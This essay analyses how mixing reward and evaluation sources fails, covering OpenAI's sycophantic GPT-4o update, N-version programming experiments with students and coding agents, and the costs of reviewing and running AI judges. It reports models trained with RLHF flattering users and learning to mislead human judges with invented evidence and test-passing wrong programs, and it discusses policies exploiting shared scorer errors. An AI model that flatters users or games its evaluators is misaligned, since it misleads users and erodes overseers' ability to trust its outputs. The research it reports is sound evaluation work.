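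The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But answers generated during training have no user ratings, so OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict them, though neither post describes this step.

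In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably amplified the shift. In its shorter post, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how the combination could still do harm, take some invented numbers. Suppose the old mix of rewards scores an honest answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer 0.6 ahead, so training still favours it, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead, and training then favours the flattering answer.

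A new signal can also weaken the primary signal without favouring flattery. If the new scores vary as much from answer to answer as the primary scores but are uncorrelated with them, an equally weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.71 with the primary signal. A policy can then gain reward through answers with mediocre primary scores.

Adding a different kind of source can therefore make a mix worse, especially if it rewards something that another source was suppressing. How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI published no results from a training run without it and says that memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

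### Mixing kinds of human feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made a more controlled comparison, although with simulated feedback and simulated robots and vehicles. They generated six types of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections of imperfect behaviour
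- scores for groups of similar situations
- comparisons between such groups

They trained a separate reward model on each type, then trained policies on the average of all six. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average matched the best single type and clearly beat the typical one. On Walker2d, a walking robot, it did no better than the typical single type. Weighting the models by the certainty of their predictions did not solve this. In preliminary tests, a subset of the types did better than all six, but a developer would have to find out which types to include.

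Averaging thus protected against choosing the worst type of feedback but did not reliably match the best, much like majority votes in panels of AI judges. Conditions in the experiment were also more favorable to mixing than they were with ChatGPT's users. Metz and colleagues derived all six types of feedback from the same true reward, with random noise added in some tests, and none of the simulated reviewers consistently preferred responses that agreed with them.

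### Positive tests and an uneasy feeling

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four main kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
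| Expert testing | Conversations with staff who know the Model Spec well | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI gives no separate result |

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it measured users' approval, which was also the basis of the new reward signal. The two sources looked like separate evidence but shared an error. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on the signal teaches the model to flatter, and the flattery then improves its A/B test results.

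The offline evaluations missed the problem because none of those that OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

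OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

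The expert testers were a different kind of source from the users, and they noticed something the other checks missed. But OpenAI combined the evidence roughly as an average does, so favourable numbers made up for the testers' unfavourable impression. A bad enough safety evaluation could block a launch, but concerns about personality could not. A warning from a different kind of source therefore protects users only if someone can act on it before release.

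OpenAI promised to start treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative or A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt in to an early trial.

If testers often feel that a good update is slightly off, giving them a strict veto would delay many good updates. The posts don't include an estimate of this delay. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so a few false alarms would probably have been acceptable. A more useful rule might be that a vague warning triggers a specific test. Once testers say the tone is wrong, reviewers can read a sample of answers and count how many flatter the user.

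### How many answers people have to read

Reviewers would not need to read many answers to detect a broad change in behaviour, provided they know what to look for. Suppose 10% of the old model's answers are flattering and 20% of the new model's are. With about 200 randomly chosen answers from each model, a standard statistical test would detect the difference about 80% of the time.

Rare failures are much harder. If a failure occurs in a share p of answers, a random sample of n answers contains none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample must be large enough that

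(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ log(0.05)/log(1 − p).

For small p, this is close to 3/p. A failure that occurs in 1 of 200 answers therefore takes about 600 reviews.

| How often the failure occurs | Reviews for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 answers | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If reviewers read 600 random answers and find no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.5%. At a million answers a day, a rate just under that would still mean nearly 5,000 failures a day.

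Reviewers can find some failures faster by sampling the answers that the proxy scores highest, where hacks are likely to be. Suppose 1 in 200 answers is a failure and all the failures are in the top-scoring tenth. Then 1 in 20 answers in that tenth is a failure, and reviewing 59 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer still needs some fully random reviews, because the guess about where the failures are may be wrong and because a targeted sample doesn't give the overall failure rate.

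### Wrong answers that reviewers approve

These figures assume that reviewers recognize a failure when they read one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes failures harder to recognize.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers about passages, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they could write and run their own tests of the programs.

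For the passages, the team trained policies with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

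| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote but failed the full set. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy.

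The team also trained models on true correctness. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the models learned to mislead more because of flaws in the reward than because of reinforcement learning itself.

The sampling figures have to allow for such mistakes. If reviewers approve 29.6% of wrong programs, as they did before training, they need about 850 reviews to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1 of 200 answers. If they approve 47.9%, they need about 1,150. No sample is large enough to catch a failure that every reviewer misses.

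The experiment is from 2024, and its models were small even then. It also didn't test experts with plenty of time, who would probably catch more. But later work suggests the same thing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test set about a marketplace, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are technically true.

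GPT-4o's flattery was easier to notice than a convincing false argument, because a reader can recognize flattery without knowing the right answer. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples may be misled in the same way as their judges. Expert testers may therefore be good at noticing an odd tone but much worse at noticing such arguments.

### Measuring shared error with one reviewer or two

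Human review can also serve as an outside reference. Developers need one because they can't detect the error the sources share from the sources' scores alone. But reviewers make mistakes too, and those mistakes make the measurement misleading.

Let e be the error in an ensemble's average score. A reviewer gives the answer a grade of q + η, where q is its true quality and η is the reviewer's own error. Subtracting the grade from the average score gives

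(q + e) − (q + η) = e − η.

If the developer measures every member of the ensemble against the same grade, the reviewer's noise η adds the same −η to each member's estimated error, so it looks exactly like an error that all members share. If η is unrelated to e, the estimated error variance of the average is Var(e) + Var(η). Disagreement between the members doesn't change, because η cancels out of every difference.

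A second reviewer with an unrelated error η₂ solves the problem. The developer computes e − η₁ and e − η₂ for each answer, multiplies them, and averages the products over many answers. Multiplying out gives

e² − e·η₁ − e·η₂ + η₁·η₂.

If the three errors are unrelated and average zero, the last three terms also average zero, which leaves Var(e). Averaging the two grades would only halve the noise.

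Afrin and Shihab checked this on simulated data with a true variance of 0.625. With one anchor whose noise had a variance of 1, the estimate was 1.626. With two such anchors, it was 0.623.

Real reviewers are unlikely to meet the conditions. Wen and colleagues found that people's verdicts on programs correlated at 0.49 with true correctness and at 0.63 with each other. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, their verdicts would correlate with each other at only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The judges evidently shared many mistakes, perhaps because they all relied on a few simple tests. These shared mistakes increase the ensemble's apparent shared error in the two-anchor formula.

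A bias that reviewers share with the ensemble has the opposite effect. Suppose the reward models and both reviewers overrate flattering answers by the same amount. The bias then cancels in both e − η₁ and e − η₂, and the method detects no shared error from flattery. This is likely if a developer audits reward models trained on users' preferences by asking more users.

Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge. Their own learned anchors were the two scoring models whose rankings conflicted on open-ended prompts. On the mathematics problems with at least one correct candidate, the models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. The open-ended prompts had no answer key, so nobody could say which model's rankings were more accurate.

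The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used it to build a *certificate*, an upper limit on the error variance that holds with a chosen probability. For each problem, they took two answers and compared the ensemble's score difference with each anchor's. To the resulting estimate they added a margin for sampling error,

4 × √(log(1/δ)/(2m)),

where m is the number of answer pairs and δ, the permitted chance of error, was 0.025. The 4 comes from the widest range that the score differences could have.

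A test on school mathematics used exact answer matching as an error-free anchor and a reward model as the second source. With 80 pairs, the margin was 0.61, while the estimated variance was typically 0.017. The certificate was useless for all 855 combinations of ensemble, scoring rule and number of candidates. Shrinking the margin to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, which is years of work for one reviewer.

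The margin uses only the range of the errors, so a method that also used their observed spread would probably need fewer pairs. That method would still depend on the anchors' errors being unrelated.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Developers may hope to get a better estimate from a few human labels by adding many cheap verdicts from an AI judge. Suppose the judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. People also grade a random 200 of those answers and approve 70%, while the judge approves 82% of the same 200. The judge's approval rate is about 12 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the share people would approve is 68%.

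This correction removes the judge's average bias, but it has its own sampling error because it rests on only 200 human labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, with unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting, such methods can save a fraction ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves 81%.

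"Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier" shows that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives. Newly released models are often better than the available judges, so this limit applies to the models developers most need help evaluating.

The saving can fall below half. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge answers 85% correctly and approves the model's answer only if it matches its own. If the two make unrelated mistakes and never give the same wrong answer, using the judge saves about 36% of the labels. If the judge instead gives the same answer as the model on half of the questions the model gets wrong, and still approves 85% of the model's correct answers, the saving drops to about 7%. Shared errors therefore make human labels harder to replace.

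In experiments on a general knowledge test and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

They also show that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by up to ten points, and that the error can differ from model to model. On the knowledge test, a judge that was 79% accurate ranked ten leading models badly out of order.

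The formula applies to any proxy score, including ratings from untrained people in place of experts. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with expert verdicts, even an unlimited number of them would reduce the number of expert labels needed by only 9%. The ratings could still help find complaints that an expert should review.

Many developers don't make even this correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as true or adjust them using rules of thumb. The paper proposes building the judge's rates of correct and false approvals into the estimate.

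Human labels are also hard to keep up to date. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of AI performance on business decisions, presents human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended tasks, but notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. The organization running the study also loses access to its original experts over time, so it can't just add each new model to the old results and eventually has to repeat the whole study.

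## Independently written programs: the N-version experiments

The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues still made many of the same mistakes. Software engineers had this problem decades earlier with *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output.

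The idea of N-version programming comes from hardware, where engineers install three copies of a component in case one breaks. Three copies of one program would contain the same bugs, so separate teams have to write the versions. If three versions each fail on 1 in 1,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a million. Supporters hoped that each version would therefore need less testing. By the mid-1980s, Swedish railways were running two versions of their signalling software and turning the signals red if the outputs differed.

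### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program that reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but not each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the screening would not filter out shared faults.

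Every version then ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared its outputs with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests, and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values differed. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Independent versions will sometimes fail on the same input by chance. To work out how often, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the versions' observed failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is

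P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

The probability that two or more fail is then P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed rates, this comes to about 127 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The test statistic is

z = (K − n·P_more) / √(n·P_more·(1 − P_more)),

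where n is the number of inputs and K the number on which at least two versions failed. It measures how many standard deviations K lies above the expected number. A value above 2.33 rejects independence at the 99% level, and z was 100.51.

Majority voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of 17, from about 700 inputs per million for single versions to about 40 for triples. If the versions had failed independently, the triples would have failed on about one input per million.

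### Where the shared failures came from

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved more than one program. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. One of these versions failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed whenever the second did.

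Versions with the same fault don't always fail on the same inputs. Four versions compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the program's rounded comparisons. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per version, but versions failed together because of it on only eight inputs. Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that seemingly unrelated mistakes could cause correlated failures, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the program.

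This fits a model by Eckhardt and Lee that Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + Var(θ).

The first term is the joint failure rate under independence. The second term is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so versions can fail together more often than they would under independence, even if their programmers never communicate. Suppose 1 in 1,000 inputs is hard, each version fails on half of the hard inputs, and no version fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 500 inputs per million, and two versions fail together on 250 per million, compared with 0.25 per million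 under independence. A majority vote among three such versions also fails on 500 inputs per million, so it is no more reliable than a single version.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that come from two different development processes, A and B:

average of θ_A·θ_B = (average of θ_A)(average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if A and B failed independently. This is the theoretical case for deliberate diversity, and it also applies to mixing different kinds of scorers.

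### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA criticized the experiment for years, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics mainly objected that the programming process had been too casual, since the versions were a class project with no required development method and 200 tests were too few. Avizienis thought a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement and came after the students' own testing. They also pointed out that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, although they conceded that one of those experiments may have used especially difficult inputs.

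The critics also pointed to their own six-version experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that this experiment had counted faults instead of measuring whether versions failed on the same inputs. Later testing found five more faults, two of which were an identical pair. Five faults is a tiny sample, but the result fits Knight and Leveson's suggestion that testing tends to remove individual faults and leave shared ones.

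The two teams also disagreed about how much room the students had to write different programs. The UCLA team noted that the anti-missile specification was only six pages long, compared with 64 for its own. Knight and Leveson said theirs was short because it left out all algorithms. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the designs much more alike.

One critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a system hasn't failed if most versions are wrong but their outputs differ, because the voter can detect that there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. I think this depends on the application, because a railway can stop its trains when two programs give different outputs, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

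The strongest remaining objection is that the experiment used one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that the result might not extend to other programs. However, a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities also rejected independence. The critics' argument about process has some support too. In another test of 20 programs, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that fewer than 12% of 61 faults were correlated and that proper testing would easily have caught most of them. The two difficult shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification. Almeida and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment in which better training and a stable specification greatly reduced coincident failures.

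### Forty-eight versions from coding agents

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, which kept the method rare. AI coding agents, in which a language model writes, runs and corrects code, make extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They generated one program from each of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, drawn from five agents, 23 models and three languages (Python, Rust and Pascal). Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

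| Result on one million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of a single version | 702 | 387.44 |
| Inputs on which at least two versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, expected under independence | about 127 | 115.36 |
| Mean failures of a majority-voting triple | about 40 | 130.99 |

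The agents' versions failed less often on average than the students' versions, but the agents' triples failed more often than the students' triples. The comparison is rough because Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly at random, while Knight and Leveson used a distribution that Boeing staff considered realistic.

The agents' failures also overlapped strongly. The 21 versions that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these pairs both versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 combined versions from different agents and 81 combined versions in different programming languages.

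Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the first circle has a radius of 13 and the second a radius of 5. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a faulty version reports that they don't.

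Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The circle mistake seems to be a case of difficulty, since the agents got the geometry wrong. Two other conditions are ambiguous about which of two equivalent angles to compare. With rounded comparisons, the choice can change the answer in borderline cases, and a version "fails" those cases if it chose differently from the researchers' reference program. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found no common faults caused by the specification, so what counts as ambiguous is partly a matter of judgement.

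Majority voting cut the mean number of failures from 387.44 to 130.99. Of the 17,296 possible triples, 11,844 (68%) never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But the single-version average was inflated by one version that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures.

The published figures fit the simple assumption that 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 triples, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18, so their majority is wrong on all 419 inputs. The average over all triples is therefore 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 ≈ 131 failures, almost exactly the reported mean. Voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one version, but it reduced the chance of the shared mistake only from 38% to 31%. A much larger panel would probably outvote the mistake, because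 most versions don't make it. If most versions did, adding more would make the result worse.

None of the 11 Codex versions that passed the entry tests had any failures. A developer who knew this in advance could have used any one of them and done better than the average triple.

### Does deliberate diversity help?

Ron and colleagues produced only one program per combination, for a single specification. In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a broader comparison, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They removed programs that failed any of three basic tests, then had the rest vote in groups of three or five.

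Single programs solved 88% of problems, groups of three 90%, and groups of five 91%. The main measure was the gain from voting divided by the gain voting would bring if the programs failed independently. For example, if voting raises the success rate from 88% to 91%, but would raise it to 95% with independent failures, the ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. The table gives the actual ratios for groups of three.

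| What the group shares or varies | Same for all three | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt made little difference. But even mixed-model groups achieved less than half of the possible gain, and groups of five achieved no larger a share than groups of three. The best pair of models solved 97% of problems, while its stronger member, gpt-oss-120b, solved 98% alone. As with panels of judges, a developer who can identify the best model may not need a mixture.

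Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to see why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when their failures are weakly correlated. The study did not include the largest frontier models, so stronger models may fail less often or in different ways.

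Almeida and colleagues, also in July 2026, looked for more diversity in human-written programs. They compared programs from 14 models with human submissions to an online programming contest, written before language models were common. The programs were written for three small mathematical tasks. The study counted a pair as failing only if both programs were wrong, and measured how many times less often the average pair failed than the average single program. If failures are independent, this number is 1 divided by the single program's failure rate.

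| Task and single-program failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a number sequence, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Divisibility of factorials, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

Pairs of one human program and one AI program did best in both cases, and in parts of the first task they did better than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller's model explains this by negative covariance. On 3,725 of that task's 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of human programs failed, but only about 2.5% of those from commercial AI models did. The researchers had to make sure that each pair contained one of each kind, because when they pooled all the programs and drew pairs at random, the improvement on the first task was only 561-fold.

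Pairs of AI programs in different languages also did well, which seems to contradict Ron and colleagues. The type of mistake may explain this, because a wrong idea about circles produces the same wrong answer in every language, whereas mistakes in handling large numbers depend much more on the language. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, made pairs of AI programs fail together less often on two tasks, but it also produced fewer working programs and did not improve the human–AI pairs.

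The large numbers should be read with caution. Almeida and colleagues compared very reliable programs by discarding the worst ones step by step, so a few remaining faults can dominate the result. One pairing of human programs with those from open-weight models improved reliability by a factor of 2.9 million, but the researchers call that figure deceptive because nearly all the reliability came from the human programs. The tasks were also small puzzles whose solutions have long been online, so those solutions may have been in the models' training data.

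### How far the analogy reaches

A pair in this last study fails only when both versions are wrong at once, just as a gate lets a bad answer through only when every check is wrong. Majority voting is closer to a panel of judges. In both cases, the versions or judges share instructions, so a flawed rubric can mislead every judge much as an ambiguous specification misleads every programmer.

Most of these experiments are a better test of ensembles than of mixed sources, because all the versions do the same job. A National Academies report describes the criteria that American nuclear regulators set out in 1996 for deciding whether digital systems are diverse enough. The regulators accept systems with different functions from the same vendor, and also systems with the same function from different vendors, which they call "nameplate" diversity. Judges from different companies have nameplate diversity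 if they grade against the same rubric. An answer key and a reward model do different jobs, so the N-version results may underestimate how much combining them helps.

Program outputs also differ from scores in that two faulty versions of a program that can return any number will often return different wrong numbers, which a voter can notice. Two checks that wrongly accept the same answer always agree. Knight and Leveson's program was like the checks in this respect, because each of its 241 outputs could only be true or false.

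The most important difference is where the inputs come from. Each experiment tested its versions on a fixed set of inputs, and nothing changed the inputs to make the versions fail. In such a system, a shared fault that affects 419 inputs in a million might go unnoticed for years. A policy, however, produces the inputs that its scorers grade, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common.

Suppose a panel of scorers wrongly gives top marks to 419 of every million answers that an untrained policy writes. In best-of-n with 1,000 answers, the chance that at least one exploits the error is about 34%. In reinforcement learning with 256 answers per step, such an answer appears about once every nine steps at first. Each time, training makes similar answers more likely, so 419 in a million is only the starting rate. Ron and colleagues' average of 131 failures per triple likewise applies only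 before anyone optimizes against the panel.

Nogueira and colleagues tested the contest programs separately on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their measure of how far shared failures exceeded chance rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on edge cases, and the gap between same-model and mixed-model pairs widened. Mixing models was therefore more useful on edge cases, but programs from different models still failed together more often there than on ordinary inputs. The researchers chose these edge cases in advance, whereas a policy under training would keep searching for new ones.

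## What a mixed set of sources costs to build and run

Copies of one scorer mainly require computing power, because one training script produces all of them and they all run the same way. A mixed set may need less hardware, but someone has to build, connect, calibrate and repair each kind of source.

### Separate copies and shared models

Banerjee and colleagues report that a reward model with 2 billion parameters takes up 9.34 GB on disk, so ten separate ones would take about 90 GB. Their ten scoring heads on one shared model add only 20,480 weights, so the total is still about 9.34 GB.

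Training time falls too. The team trained the first model for 51 hours on four GPUs, then froze it and trained the ten heads in 7 hours. Ten separate runs would have taken 510 hours instead of 58. The team never built the ten separate models, so the 90 GB and the 510 hours are projections. The difference in storage is much greater for large models. At four bytes per parameter, five copies of a 70-billion-parameter reward model would take up 1.4 TB.

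The shared model that makes this saving possible also makes the heads less diverse. It turns each answer into 2,048 numbers, and each head multiplies those numbers by its weights and adds up the results. If the shared model produces the same numbers for a real legal citation and an invented one, each of the ten heads must give both the same score. With separate models, some could tell the two apart. In Google's T5 experiment, separately pretrained reward models mostly resisted hacking better than ones that shared their pretraining, which suggests that the lost diversity matters.

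Early results for shared models looked better than this. In 2024, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* compared three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model with three separate reward models of the same size. Both setups used the lowest of the three scores as the reward and reached similar true scores, as measured by a larger "gold" model. The team trained the shared model for one pass over the data and each of the three separate models for three passes, so the shared version needed about a ninth of the training compute. Unlike Banerjee and colleagues, they trained the shared model along with its heads.

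However, the gold model came from the same OPT family as the reward models, so any mistake OPT models have in common counted as correct. The test therefore could not detect the loss that sharing is most likely to cause.

### The work in one training step

Suppose a training step has 1,000 prompts and the policy writes 8 answers to each, for a total of 8,000. The table shows how much work different sources need for one step and for a 500-step run.

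| Source | One step | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate reward models | 40,000 passes through a model | 20 million |
| Five heads on one shared model | 8,000 passes | 4 million |
| AI judge, ten criteria in separate calls | 80,000 calls | 40 million |
| AI judge, all ten criteria in one call | 8,000 calls | 4 million |
| Human review of 1% of answers, five minutes each | 6 hours 40 minutes | 3,333 hours |

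Rao and Callison-Burch recorded what their judges cost in September 2026. A thousand verdicts on single criteria cost $0.37 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.84 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $4.11 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and $0.013 from the decision model Jev. At those prices, the 80,000 verdicts for each step would cost about $30 from Luna, $67 from DeepSeek, $329 from Gemini and $1 from Jev. Over 500 steps, the totals would be about $15,000, $33,000, $164,000 and $500, respectively. Longer answers than the ones in their study would cost more to judge.

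If reviewers earn $50 an hour, having people review 1% of answers costs $333 per step, about the same as having Gemini grade every answer. Ten reviewers working at once would need 40 minutes per step, and waiting for them 500 times would add two weeks to a run. Human review therefore has to run alongside training as an audit, rather than inside each step.

### Keeping scores on one scale

Even identically configured reward models do not produce directly comparable scores. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan had ten such models score the same answers from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the variance of the ten scores for a good answer averaged 4.71, so scores typically differed from their mean by about two points. The variance of the gap between a good answer and a bad one averaged only 0.09, because the models differed mainly in that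 some gave higher scores to everything. On chat questions, the two variances were 4.22 and 2.37, so much of the disagreement was about how much better the good answer was.

Constant offsets between models' scores are harmless in an average, because they add the same amount to every answer, but they can ruin a rule that uses the lowest score. If one model scores everything two points below the others, it will set the reward nearly every time, and the developer will have paid for an ensemble but will in effect be using one model. Subtracting each model's score for a baseline answer, as Meta did for its reward models, removes the offset.

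Mixed sources need more work than an ensemble of one model type. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives its judge and its rule-based check similar score ranges, but this doesn't guarantee that the 9:1 weights work as intended, because a source affects the ranking of answers only to the extent that its weighted scores vary between answers.

Some invented numbers show how this changes during training. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 3 early on, and half the answers pass the check, so its scores (0 or 25) have a standard deviation of 12.5. After weighting, these become 2.7 for the judge and 1.25 for the check, so the judge has about twice the influence. Later, the policy has learned to produce answers the judge scores highly, and the judge's scores bunch together with a standard deviation of 1. If half the answers still pass the check, the weighted figures are 0.9 for the judge and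 1.25 for the check, so the check now has more influence even though the weights are the same.

A developer could rescale each source to the same spread in every batch, but when a source gives nearly every answer the same score, this magnifies differences that are mostly noise. It also helps to have every source periodically rescore a fixed set of, say, 300 reference answers. If a source's scores on this set change, the source has changed, and if only its training scores change, the policy has changed. With ten criteria, each test takes 3,000 judge calls, which cost between $1 and $12 at the prices above for the three language models.

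### Waiting for the slowest source

When several sources grade a batch at the same time, the step takes as long as the slowest one. Jev gave all of Rao and Callison-Burch's 5,003 verdicts in 29 seconds. Luna and Gemini took about 15 minutes, and DeepSeek took 105 minutes, even though the team sent DeepSeek four times as many simultaneous requests as Jev on most of the material. A vendor's request limits can matter more than the model's speed. Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model in the study, accepted at most ten requests per second, so 8,000 answers would take over 13 minutes even if it graded each one instantly.

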